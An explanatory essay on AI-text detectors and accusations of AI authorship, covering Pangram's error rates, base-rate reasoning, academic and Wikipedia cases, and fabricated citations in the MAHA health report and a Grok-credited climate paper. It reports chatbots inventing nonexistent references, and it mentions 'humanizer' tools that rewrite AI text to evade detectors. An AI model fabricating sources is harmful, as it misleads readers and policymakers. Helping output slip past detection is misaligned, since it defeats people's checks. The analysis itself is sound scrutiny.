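An average false positive rate can conceal a much higher rate for one group, as it did in 2023. Pangram now reports no errors on the 91 TOEFL essays, but Masrour and colleagues warn in the same model card that companies can easily train on a public benchmark. Also, 91 texts without an error only rule out rates above 3.3%. The company's broader test is more useful. It found a false positive rate of 0.032% on second-language English, against 0.01% in general. Pangram calls the difference insignificant, although the second-language rate is about three times the general one. Both are far below the 1.4% that Pangram cites for Turnitin on second-language texts of more than 300 words.

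Second-language writers now risk being flagged for using AI to polish their English. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, describe a test on letters to a dermatology journal by American authors and by authors from three Asian countries. Detectors classified nearly all the original letters as human-written. After an AI polished the letters, detectors classified 75 to 85% of them as AI-generated, whatever the authors' background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object that an American address is a poor sign of a native speaker, and note that only 15 to 25% of the polished letters were flagged with high confidence. But if polishing sets off detectors for everyone, people with more reason to polish their English will be flagged more often, even by an unbiased detector.

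*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a larger audit, found the same sensitivity. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of its research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The study treats these flags as a false positive risk because a person wrote the originals. That is debatable, since the edited abstracts do contain AI wording. The study's threshold was a score of 0.5, where Pangram 3.3 starts to label text "moderately AI-assisted", which is about right. The writer is treated unfairly when someone later shortens that label to "AI wrote it".

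The same study found that fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts remained detectable after being run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to look human. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram missed at most 5% of texts after one such program. The results probably differ because the studies used different humanizers or kinds of text. They suggest that detectors catch casual users of AI more often than people determined to hide their use of it.

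Pangram admits that its detector is weaker on formulaic writing. Masrour and colleagues give a false positive rate of 0.49% for poetry, about 1 in 200, and 0.02% for English academic writing. They also list kinds of text that are more prone to false flags, including bullet points, instructions, technical manuals, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations, and official reports contain a lot of such text. The company also noticed a slight rise in false positives on human texts that had gone through Google Translate. The rate on the card is 0.17%, or one text in a sample of 600.

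The evidence on autistic writers is mostly anecdotal. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI, but says that nobody has shown that autistic writing has the low perplexity that Liang and colleagues found in second-language prose.

### Verdicts that change

deBoer's essay, which Pangram cleared as a whole while flagging a passage of 300 words, had a further layer. When he broke the flagged passage into smaller pieces, Pangram cleared those as well. This is less paradoxical than it looks, because the classifier judges each stretch of text in the company of its neighbours, and 300 words alone are a different input from the same 300 words inside 5,000. It is still a serious problem for anyone using the result as proof, because the accuser decides where to cut. Utomo thinks Pangram 4 reduces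 the effect without removing it and advises scanning the whole document once.

Results also change over time. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, describes how James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal rescanned three of the newspaper's opinion pieces that a University of Maryland study had marked as containing AI text. All three received different labels from those in the study's database. One "mixed" piece was now labeled fully human and another fully AI. Pangram had released new versions since the summer of 2025, when the articles in the study appeared, which may explain some of the changes, but posted screenshots rarely show which version was used.

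deBoer also set out to write a paragraph that Pangram would wrongly flag. It took him about fifteen minutes to produce 100 words, on free school lunches as a path to communism, that it rated 100% AI with high confidence. The founder answered that any classifier can be fooled on purpose, as an airport scanner can with a gun-shaped object, and that such cases belong in a separate account from error rates on ordinary writing. deBoer had anticipated this. Some people write like that without trying, he argued, so a better comparison is a bridge that fails under a load some trucks routinely carry.

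Pangram evidently flags human writing by mistake only rarely in large samples, so the audits support the founder's position on how often this happens. They don't resolve deBoer's worry about which writers are affected.

### A million innocent texts

Suppose readers scan a million texts, all written without AI, using a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human texts. It will flag about 100. Readers post screenshots of these results but not of the rest, because a text that passes isn't news. Under each screenshot, someone quotes the error rate and concludes that the writer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent, when in fact every flagged writer is innocent.

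A million scans is a realistic number. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack arranged in 2026 for readers to scan posts with Pangram. Real pools also contain AI writing, which makes any given flag more likely to be correct. If 50,000 AI texts were added and the detector caught 95% of them, there would be 47,500 correct flags and the same 100 false ones, so about one flag in 476 would be wrong.

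Accusers, though, choose to scan people they already dislike, or authors whose exposure would make a good story. Some of those authors belong to groups that hardly use AI. In such groups, a larger share of flags are false, so each flag is weaker evidence. An accuser can also keep scanning until a detector flags something. Requarth cites a calculation by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. If students each hand in 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years and instructors scan all of it, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 means that between 5 and 10% of students would be falsely flagged at least once. deBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT's release. At the same rate, and if errors are independent, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of them would be falsely flagged.

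A detector's errors are probably not independent. Suppose 10,000 people each write 100 texts, and a detector wrongly flags 100 of the million. Those flags might fall on 100 different people, or all on one person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. The published false positive rate would be 1 in 10,000 either way. Utomo quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who makes this objection to people who treat ten flags on one writer as ten separate proofs.

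Scanning what a writer published before ChatGPT is a good way to test whether their style triggers a detector. If the old work is flagged too, as some of Danco's posts from 2019 and 2020 were, the writer's style is causing the flags. If only the new work is flagged, style alone is a poor explanation.

The test is imperfect because people's writing changes, and some people now read chatbot prose all day. The same problem affects error rates. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* argues that false positive rates are trustworthy because anyone can measure them on writing from before AI. But those measurements show how the detector treats people who had never read a chatbot. No comparable sample exists for people writing in 2026, since nobody can be sure which texts are human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram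 flagged 14.9% of the unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and the study could not establish how many of those flags were mistakes, though most may well be correct. Pangram trains on human text from 2021 and earlier, and says it is researching how to keep up as language shifts.

### One writer or a hundred thousand texts

Much of this matters less to someone studying a large collection, because a known error rate can be subtracted from a total. If a detector flags a share q of the texts, then, with the false positive rate f and the share of AI texts caught s, the actual share of AI texts is

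b = (q − f) / (s − f)

If Pangram flags 5,000 of 100,000 abstracts, the error rates from the study of AI-rewritten abstracts imply that about 20 of those flags are false. Missed AI texts affect the estimate far more. The true share is 6.8% if Pangram catches 73.5% of AI texts, as in the social sciences, and 9.1% if it catches 54.8%, as in the health sciences. A researcher can use this range without knowing which abstracts were falsely flagged, and no one needs to identify them as long as the study doesn't name any authors.

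Researchers can also allow for some false positives. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counts a book as having substantial AI text only if Pangram flags more than a quarter of its passages, so one error in a long novel doesn't change how the book is classified. The American Association for Cancer Research used Pangram on tens of thousands of submissions and found a sharp rise in suspected AI text after ChatGPT's release. False positives can't easily explain that rise unless they increased at the same time.

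Requarth first argued that detectors were useful only for this kind of work. In April 2026, after arguing with Pangram's chief executive and calling independent computer scientists, he published a correction saying that Pangram was quite accurate on text written entirely by AI, even on short passages. He kept two narrower objections, that companies' error rates may not hold in real use and that it is wrong for a company to seek customers by shaming people.

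His correction seems right, and it shifts the dispute from whether AI was used to how much it wrote and what the person did. A Pangram flag on a long piece of ordinary prose is substantial evidence that AI produced some of the wording. It is much weaker evidence on those other two questions, and weaker still if the text is short or formulaic, or if the accuser went looking for a passage that would be flagged.

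Jabarian and Imas similarly advise schools to set a strict cap on false positives and accept more missed AI text, which would also avoid flagging most students who only had their grammar corrected. They do not expect their results to last, and propose regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests that regulators impose on banks.

The companies' written advice is more cautious than their marketing. Turnitin says its tool should not be the sole basis for action against a student. OriginalityAI's terms forbid using a result about a person for any purpose that could affect them legally or materially. In its 2024 technical report, Pangram strongly advised against using its classifier to decide academic misconduct cases without other evidence.

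Two years later Spero announced on X that Pangram had scanned 871 articles by a named Guardian journalist and flagged nine, from two weeks in February 2026, as fully AI-generated. He called the results "receipts". They were better than most detector evidence because the articles covered six years and the older ones served as a check on the journalist's style. But by the standard of Pangram's own report, the accusation still needed evidence other than Pangram's results.

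## Scientists accused, and how well people recognise AI writing

Many accusations against scientists involve no AI detector. In an essay for Nature in February 2024, the ecologist E. M. Wolkovich wrote that a reviewer had called a paper she submitted to a journal "obviously ChatGPT". The editor vaguely agreed, finding "the writing style unusual", and the journal invited her to resubmit.

Wolkovich says she didn't use ChatGPT for any of the manuscript, and that the reviewer gave no evidence that she had. She regards passing off a machine's text as your own as fraud, and she would not accuse a colleague of data fraud without evidence. She accepts that the reviewer may not have meant the remark so harshly. But the journal's response makes sense only if nobody there took the charge seriously, and in that case the editor had no reason to repeat it. An editor who believed it should have asked her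 about it before doing anything else.

Wolkovich could answer the accusation better than most authors. She writes in plain text files, using the typesetting language LaTeX, and tracks them with Git, a program that records the changes in each version she saves, along with a date and a short message. Her messages included "finally writing!" and "Another 25 mins of writing progress!" An editor could have checked the versions to see whether the paragraphs developed gradually or were added already finished. She also considered comparing the manuscript's style with that of her papers from before ChatGPT existed.

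Neither check is conclusive, and she says that Git is "not an ironclad system". She was more bothered by having to spend time proving that she was not a chatbot when the reviewer had spent none proving the accusation. She now plans to record her changes daily from the start of each project.

### Six references in a book on AI

In February 2026 Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, published *The AI Paradox*, a popular book about the future of AI. Someone then complained to Sweden's national committee on research misconduct, according to PCh24.pl's *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026), a Polish news report. The complainant alleged that six of the book's references pointed to sources that do not exist, which other people could check, and that AI had generated some of the text.

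Dignum replied in the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter that AI had not invented the references, and that the errors arose when LaTeX converted her bibliography incorrectly. Her first language is Portuguese, and she had used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to polish her English, sometimes by asking whether a sentence was clear enough. She estimated that this affected a few sentences in each chapter, at most 10% of the text, but said she hadn't counted.

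Her explanation of the references can be tested. Conversion software may drop a journal's name or attach a title to the wrong authors, but each damaged entry starts from a real work. If Dignum's original bibliography file contained a real source for each of the six, the charge that they were invented would be false. That wouldn't prove that LaTeX was responsible, since a chatbot can garble a real reference as well as make one up. If even one of the six had no real source, bad conversion could not explain it.

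The committee dismissed the case in September 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports. Dignum again denied that the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes".

The dismissal means that no misconduct finding stands against Dignum, but it does not by itself establish that the references were real. Swedish law defines research misconduct narrowly, as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in research, committed deliberately or through gross negligence, so six faulty references do not by themselves prove it. A complaint can fail because the allegation is untrue, because the author was careless but not grossly negligent, or because the work is not research, which may be the case for a popular book. Only a finding that the allegation was untrue would clear her of it.

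A case in neighbouring Denmark ended in a finding of misconduct. Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, had included text and references made up by AI in a research manuscript, according to University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*. The ruling was the first of its kind and may influence later cases. Because Bonde's text was a research manuscript, the case did not address whether misconduct rules cover popular books.

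More such cases are likely. Jonas Jeppson, who heads the Swedish committee's secretariat, would not discuss Dignum's case while it was open, but he told reporters that the committee was seeing more irregularities in references.

### A provost and a prize-winning video

In September 2026, the student newspaper at Dartmouth College in the United States reported that a detector had found AI text in published work by the provost, Santiago Schnell. He replied almost at once that he used AI for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization", among other things. The newspaper ran that statement through a detector, which flagged it too, according to Slashdot's *Researcher, Dartmouth Professor and Provost Face Accusations of Secretly Using AI* (2026). Some students saw a double standard, because colleges penalise them for using AI to do their work.

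Schnell, who had warned against AI cheating, resigned as provost after a faculty investigation found undisclosed AI assistance in some of his academic writing and in an opinion article (IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026)). The exposure was genuine and did not depend on the detector alone, because Schnell's statement and the investigation both supported it. But undisclosed assistance is a narrower charge than having AI write the work.

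Slashdot also covers a dispute over a prize-winning microscope video. Ning Xu, an optical engineering researcher at the National University of Singapore, won Nikon's 2026 competition with footage of cilia, hair-like structures that line part of the lungs. Edward Phelps, an associate professor in Florida, objected that purple structures "pop in and out of existence" and that green cilia appeared from nowhere and did not match the known size of cilia. Ian Donovan, a doctoral student, ran the video through Google's Gemini, which reported an invisible Google watermark indicating that AI had generated at least part of it. Xu acknowledged using an AI model to colour greyscale data in post-processing, but denied breaking the rules, which ban AI-generated videos. On 1 October Nikon was still reviewing the evidence.

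### The untrained eye

Phelps knew how big cilia are and could check the video against that. A reviewer who judges prose by its style has no comparable measurement, and most people are bad at recognising AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises the main experiments. In six of them, 4,600 participants tried to tell AI-written self-presentations from human ones and were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another study, untrained evaluators could not distinguish the output of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, from human writing, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

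Readers of poetry correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They also rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. One likely explanation is that they assumed the better poems were by humans, which leads to wrong answers when people like the AI poems more.

The formula for P, the chance that a flagged text is AI-written, applies to people as well as to software. Suppose that AI wrote 10% of the papers a journal receives, and that a reviewer correctly classifies 52% of AI papers and 52% of human ones. Then s is 0.52, f is 0.48, and

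P = 0.52 × 0.1 / (0.52 × 0.1 + 0.48 × 0.9) = 10.7%

The reviewer's verdict raises the chance that AI wrote the paper from 10% to 10.7%. If the reviewer had the 55% accuracy that people reached after training, the chance would rise to 12%. Unless Wolkovich's reviewer was better than most people at recognising AI writing, the confidence expressed by "obviously" was almost no evidence that AI wrote the paper.

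Some people can recognise AI writing reliably. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks…*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles in English, label each as human-written or AI-generated, and explain every decision in a paragraph. People who often used language models for writing did very well without any training or feedback. The majority vote of five of them was wrong on one of the 300 articles, which beat most of the automated detectors tested. They stayed accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" the AI text to disguise it. They relied heavily on words that chatbots overuse, but also noticed how formal, original and clear the writing was.

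With one error in 300, the true error rate could still be nearly 2%. More importantly, that one error was made by a panel deciding by majority. If each of five readers were wrong 10% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. A panel can therefore be very accurate even when each member is wrong far too often to justify accusing anyone alone. Real readers' errors probably overlap, since they look for the same words, which would reduce the panel's advantage.

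The readers also had only two labels to choose from, so the result doesn't show whether people can tell a text that AI wrote from one that AI polished, the distinction largely at issue in the Dignum and Schnell disputes. The articles were ordinary non-fiction, whereas scientific papers follow stricter conventions, which leave less room for the differences in originality and tone that these readers used.

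An editor could test whether a reviewer can recognise AI writing by asking them to sort a mix of pre-2022 papers and AI-written imitations. The reviewer's own assessment of their ability is no substitute for this test. In a survey by Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, more than 90% of the high school and college students who responded were confident that they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something.

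### What people think AI sounds like

The survey of 74 students in Vermont also asked how they recognised AI writing, and their answers contradicted each other. Some students named "flowery language" and long, over-detailed sentences, while others named "bland" vocabulary and short sentences. Some thought mistakes were a sign of AI, and others thought a lack of mistakes was. One student said AI writing had both "extremely formal" grammar and many grammatical errors.

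The students agreed most about neutrality, associating AI with writing that has no emotion or firm opinion. Morgenstern and colleagues also studied editors of the English Wikipedia, who had nearly the opposite complaint. The editors flagged text for "promotional tone", "undue emphasis on significance" and being "too enthusiastic".

Morgenstern and colleagues explain the difference by what each group expects. A balanced, detached message seems wrong from a friend, who is supposed to care about the conversation, and enthusiasm seems wrong in an encyclopedia, which is supposed to be detached. Both groups often used words like "too" and "overly", as if formality or friendliness counted as a sign of AI only when there was too much of it for the setting. The editor who found Wolkovich's style "unusual" was making the same kind of judgment. On this account, people whose writing doesn't fit the setting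 will attract suspicion whether or not they use AI.

However, both groups may be right about the AI text they see. A chatbot may well gush when asked for an encyclopedia article, and may hedge when asked about a friend's behaviour. The researchers did not check whether any of the texts came from AI, so they cannot say how much of the disagreement is error.

### Flags on Wikipedia

When Wikipedia editors suspect that a page contains AI text, they can add a tag that displays a warning banner, and they can give their reason in an optional field. Morgenstern and colleagues collected every use of the tag from October 2024 to September 2026, a total of 11,882 tags on 11,780 pages. Editors gave a reason for 6,046 of these tags, but for only 52 of the 2,717 added before December 2025.

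The researchers sorted the reasons by the kind of evidence cited:

- features of the text, such as vocabulary, structure, formatting and errors
- the content
- the author
- a general impression that something is off
- outside resources, including detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero, and *Signs of AI writing*, an essay in which Wikipedia editors list typical features

They then gave each feature a label and measured how fast the list of labels grew. Under Heaps' law, which describes the growth of vocabulary in a text, the number of distinct labels V depends on the number of times editors have used any label, N:

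V = K·N^β

K and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. β would be close to 0 if editors had settled on a fixed checklist and close to 1 if they named something new every time. The fitted value was 0.59, so the number of distinct labels grows by about half whenever the number of uses doubles. Editors were therefore still finding new signs of AI, but many of these never caught on. Of 467 labels, 212 appeared only once, together making up about 1% of all uses.

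Meanwhile, the reasons themselves shrank.

| Measure | Early in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tags with a reason of at least four words, not counting links | 63–78% (January–February) | 20–26% (August–September) |
| Tags whose reason is only a link | almost none (before June) | 30–45% |
| Median number of features in a written reason | 5 (January) | 2 (August) |
| Reasons that cite the AI noticeboard | under 25% (every month to June) | 53–70% (July onward) |

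Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of editors' reasons that named any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to below 20%. An editor who once complained of an "outline structure about challenges" might by the summer have written just "structure", or given only a link.

Until April, more than 94% of the reasons that cited an outside resource linked to *Signs of AI writing*, which tells readers what to look for. From July, most linked to the AI noticeboard, where volunteers coordinate the clean-up of AI text. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited the noticeboard, 1,475 contained nothing else.

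This habit has a reasonable defence. If volunteers have already examined a contributor's work and found AI text throughout, repeating the argument on every page would waste their time, and the linked discussion may hold more evidence than the tag's four words. The tag is also a request for maintenance on a page that anyone can edit. It does much less harm than a public charge against a named scientist, so it can rest on weaker evidence.

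A reader who sees only a link to the noticeboard learns that other editors have noticed the page, but not why. Morgenstern and colleagues worry that this gives personal judgments "the appearance of objective fact". It also spreads errors. If volunteers misjudge one contributor and then tag everything that person wrote, one mistake may produce a hundred tags.

Another reason the total of 11,882 overstates the number of separate judgments is that three editors placed about 70% of the tags. They were the first to use bare links, and other editors followed around two months later. Links still made up 47% of the other editors' reasons in September, so the trend does not depend on those three alone.

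The researchers deliberately did not assess whether the flags were right. They may mostly be right, since editors who spend months cleaning up AI text are probably more like the frequent chatbot users in Russell's experiment than like untrained readers. But the published signs are losing value as evidence, because people who want to hide their AI use can remove them automatically, while people who naturally write that way have no reason to. A program called Humanizer, based on the Wikipedia essay, instructs AI systems to remove the listed features from text, and more than 63,400 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred it.

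### "This feels very chatgpt"

Some people who say that a text sounds like AI are not really claiming that AI wrote it. Morgenstern and colleagues showed their students a short exchange about ghosting (cutting off contact without explanation). Person A says it is never acceptable. Person B replies that it is not ideal but that some situations are more complicated, and Person A answers, "this feels very chatgpt".

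Asked why, many students pointed to dashes or the opening phrase. Others thought Person A wanted to end the argument. One wrote that the remark attacked "the speaker not their argument", and another that it "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up". The answers show that some young people already recognise this tactic, but they come from a small group discussing an invented conversation, so they can't show how common it is.

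Book reviews contain a similar mixture of insult and accusation. In February and March 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer raised the suspicion that AI had written the book, and was instructed not to count books that were merely about AI. A second model's scores for a sample of the reviews closely matched the first's.

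Of the reviews, 4.4% scored 5 or more. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books, 5.4% for computer security and 1.0% for programming languages. The highest figure comes from 13 of 37 reviews, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 51%. Dibia collected the reviews that Amazon users had voted most helpful and deliberately included many one-star reviews, so the percentages describe the most visible criticism, not readers in general.

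A book's subject may lead a disappointed reader to suspect that AI wrote it. Books about generative AI may also actually contain more AI text, since many are self-published and their authors presumably like the technology. Dibia could not measure how much AI text each category contained, so the reviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. Books published before ChatGPT offer a partial check, because any suspicion that a chatbot wrote them must be false. Close to half of the computing books outside AI were that old, which may help explain why programming books drew so little suspicion.

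Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did, by 0.9 standard deviations. Some of them seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic. In the more serious accusations, several reviewers of the same book cited specific evidence, such as pages "filled with GPT responses" or an author who does not appear to exist. Most of these accusations were about a few self-published books on generative AI.

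Agreement among reviewers that AI wrote a book strengthens the charge only if they reached that view independently, and Amazon shows earlier reviews to anyone about to write one. Specific evidence is more useful because a buyer can check it by looking for the author, or by opening the book to see whether it contains pasted chatbot answers. A buyer who looks only at the average rating may miss the problem. The book that drew the most suspicion had 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews said AI had written it.

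## Documents in which AI use was real: a US health report and a climate paper

The US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health on 22 May 2025. The report attributed the rise in chronic childhood disease to ultra-processed food, environmental chemicals, inactivity and stress, and overuse of medicines, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. Kennedy called the science behind it "gold-standard". The report had 522 footnotes, and reporters could look up the sources cited in them.

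A week later, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto checked those footnotes for the American news site NOTUS. Their article, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report credited to her. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, denied writing one on steroid prescriptions for asthma, and a Google search for its exact title found only the MAHA report. Robert Findling's university confirmed that he had never written the cited article on drug advertising.

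The exposure was genuine because anyone could repeat the check without knowing anything about AI or trusting the reporter. In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) checked the supposed Keyes paper for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A search for the paper's title found no such article. Its DOI, a permanent link that journals assign to each article, led to an error page, and the cited pages of JAMA Pediatrics contained a different article by different people.

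NOTUS found seven missing sources in the MAHA report and dozens of citations with lesser errors, such as broken links and wrong issue numbers. Others were less careful with the number of missing sources. Tuquero counted four invented titles and three misdescribed papers, which match the examples NOTUS discussed individually. The academic article *MAHA report, GenAI, the Official Record, and democracy* (2025) refers to "dozens of non-existent references" and credits NOTUS with the discovery.

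### The "oaicite" tags

The Washington Post published direct evidence of chatbot use on the same day as the NOTUS story. It found that some web addresses in the report's footnotes contained the string "oaicite", in an article the Daily Herald also ran as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. It also counted at least 37 repeated footnotes and at least 21 dead links.

ChatGPT users already knew the string. In *Why is ChatGPT adding content references?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, several people complained that the chatbot was adding it to their text, in one case during a web search. In another thread, *Citation markers are added as code, in code examples*, a user asked ChatGPT about the string and was told that it was an internal citation marker, which the software normally replaces with a proper citation before the user sees it. A chatbot's account of its own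 workings is poor evidence, but OpenAI's developer guide describes a similar system, in which the model writes citation markers in a set format and other software extracts them. The forum complaints matter more because they show the string appearing in ChatGPT's output.

People have almost no reason to type "oaicite" in a footnote, so the tag is much stronger evidence of AI use than writing style is. Its absence is only weak evidence against AI use, because ChatGPT usually replaces the tag and an editor can delete any that remain.

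Like other leftover traces, the tag does not show who wrote the rest of the document or whether the tagged source is false. One tag, for example, was on a link to an article about baby formula in a New York Times product guide. The missing papers are a separate, weaker clue, since a person can also invent or garble a reference, as the dispute over Virginia Dignum's bibliography showed. Here, the tags and the missing papers together make it very likely that a chatbot invented the papers.

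The White House removed one tag between 1 and 2:30 that afternoon and another in the evening. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues". When reporters asked whether AI had helped produce the report, she replied "I can't speak to that" and referred them to the health department, according to The Daily Beast. The department did not answer Tuquero's questions.

Two days earlier, the commission had disclosed corrections to links and authors' names in notes in five citations. On the day of the NOTUS story, the White House deleted those notes and stopped marking its changes. NOTUS found this by comparing copies saved in the Wayback Machine, an online archive. Without saved copies, readers would have had only the reporters' word that the report had contained the tags and cited the missing papers.

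### Missing sources and the use of a chatbot

Critics often treated the missing sources and the use of AI as a single scandal. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned "fake science and AI-generated studies", and the physician Céline Gounder told CBS News that there were "fingerprints of AI all over this report". But the missing sources would damage the report just as much if a person had invented them. If ChatGPT had found 522 real studies and described them all correctly, the tags would be embarrassing but would not weaken the report's claims.

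The use of a chatbot explains how the error happened. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Tuquero that models often invent a reference when they find no exact match, especially when the user wants support for a specific point. Readers therefore have reason to check the other footnotes. "Formatting" is also a poor excuse, because a formatting fault can't produce a citation to a study that doesn't exist.

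In June 2026 Kennedy's department changed its rules for teenage pregnancy prevention grants, requiring every funded programme to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties and two organisations sued. One of their lawyers checked the seven references cited in support of the idea, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Two of the articles appeared to be invented. Three more were credited to real authors but to journals that had never published them. Those authors had written similar articles, but these did not support the department's claims.

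Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and suspended the new grant rules while the case continues. By law, three-quarters of the grant money must go to programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the department admitted in its own notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy. Cooper wrote that the department may hold its own views on teenage pregnancy but may not impose conditions that are "unreasonable or unexplained". That objection would apply equally if a person had made up the articles, so Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), is misleading. Cooper stopped the department from applying the rules because they lacked evidence.

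### Did the substance stand?

The health department responded to the MAHA revelations by saying that it had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" and that the report's substance "remains the same". Within a day or so, the White House had changed at least 18 citations and replaced all seven missing sources. Readers can test whether the substance stayed the same by comparing the original claims with the corrected ones. The table combines examples from NOTUS and Tuquero.

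| Original claim | Problem with the source | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents report anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | The paper does not exist | A real survey report gives 21% and 17% |
| Advertising is linked to "inappropriate parental requests" for antidepressants | The paper does not exist | A weaker claim that advertising "is believed to encourage" use, citing a study of 1994–2001 data |
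| 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed drugs | The paper does not exist | The figures are gone, and a real study of one Texas programme supports a vaguer claim |
| Therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs in children | The cited review did not study therapy | The new source studied adults |
| School recess and physical education have declined since the 1970s | Wrong title, year and journal | The details are correct, but the study compares classroom behaviour with and without recess |

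Only the first of the five claims was supported without being weakened. The White House weakened the next two, which would have been unnecessary if the errors had been in the formatting. The last two still lacked support.

Tuquero judged that the papers that replaced the invented ones supported the report's findings, but Farber disagrees about his own study. The study covered a single Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) between 2011 and 2015, and he says that generalising from it to the whole country takes a "tremendous leap of faith". Pim Cuijpers, who wrote the new source on therapy, told NOTUS that it cannot be used for adolescents and that there is no evidence that therapy works better than antidepressants for them.

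Three of the five claims are about medicines, so the department's reply is weakest for the part of the report that says American children take too many of them. The examples provide little evidence about the parts on ultra-processed food or chemicals. Reporters chose which errors to pursue, so the examples can't show what share of the 522 footnotes is wrong.

Georges Benjamin of the American Public Health Association went further, telling the Post that the report "should be junked" because readers can't believe what is in it. The seven missing sources are 1.3% of the footnotes, and the anxiety figures were about right. Still, few policymakers will check 522 references, so Benjamin had good reason to say they shouldn't rely on the report until somebody had checked them.

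### A chatbot as lead author

Two months before the MAHA report, Cohler, Legates and colleagues (2025) openly listed Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author on their paper *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*. They argue that natural causes, including changes in the sun, explain recent warming better than human emissions do. Robert Malone, a doctor known for contrarian claims about Covid-19, promoted the paper in a blog post that drew more than a million views.

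In *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, a fact check for the news agency AFP, Jacob describes how promoters presented such AI-written research as neutral and strictly logical. This claim is appealing because a chatbot has no career to protect and receives no research grants. The human authors encouraged this impression by calling the paper Grok's "true belief".

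Their own description of the work undermines it. They write that Grok drafted the entire manuscript, but also that it revised its assessment after they pointed out that it had not considered recent papers by Hermann Harde and Willie Soon. Soon is one of the human authors, and Harde is the journal's editor-in-chief. Ten of the paper's 47 references have Soon or Harde as an author. The humans also had to correct "numerous inaccuracies" in Grok's citations, as someone should have done for the MAHA report, but they missed some. Two citation numbers in the conclusion, supposedly for studies by Harde and Soon, lead to a paper on Antarctic ice and a page of US temperature data.

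Elisabeth Bik, who investigates scientific misconduct, pointed out that the authors had not published their prompts. Their press release, which Grok drafted, called this a double standard because nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thought processes (Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*). But a prompt is an instruction, more like a survey question than a private thought, and researchers routinely publish survey questions. If Grok's authorship is meant to show objectivity, readers need the prompts to judge whether Grok reached the conclusion unaided or its co-authors steered it there. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point to Jacob: anyone can say that an AI wrote something and that it is therefore unbiased.

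Grok's account on X later denied writing the paper and called it "scientifically unsound". The human authors responded that an older version of Grok had produced the denial. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* attributes the denial to the same version and takes it as a sign that the lead-author credit is wrong. Neither statement from Grok deserves much weight. A chatbot answering strangers on X presumably has no record of the authors' sessions. If it changes its assessment when a user supplies different papers, it can also be led to condemn the paper or endorse it.

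### Criticism of the author and criticism of the argument

Many critics cited Grok's authorship as a reason to distrust the paper. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* calls it "evidence against the paper's credibility", because chatbots often get facts wrong and cannot take responsibility for a paper. It adds that the journal accepted the paper in 12 days, does not appear in several major databases, and exists to publish work that contradicts mainstream climate science. Mark Neff, a professor of environmental sciences, told Jacob "This is not research" and said that language models only predict words.

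The journal's record is a good reason not to treat "peer-reviewed" as a guarantee. The points about Grok are weaker, because four people also signed the paper and could answer for it, and Neff's objection would apply equally to a correct paper written the same way. None of these criticisms identifies a false statement in the paper's argument, so the authors could reply by challenging their critics to "bring data, not defamation".

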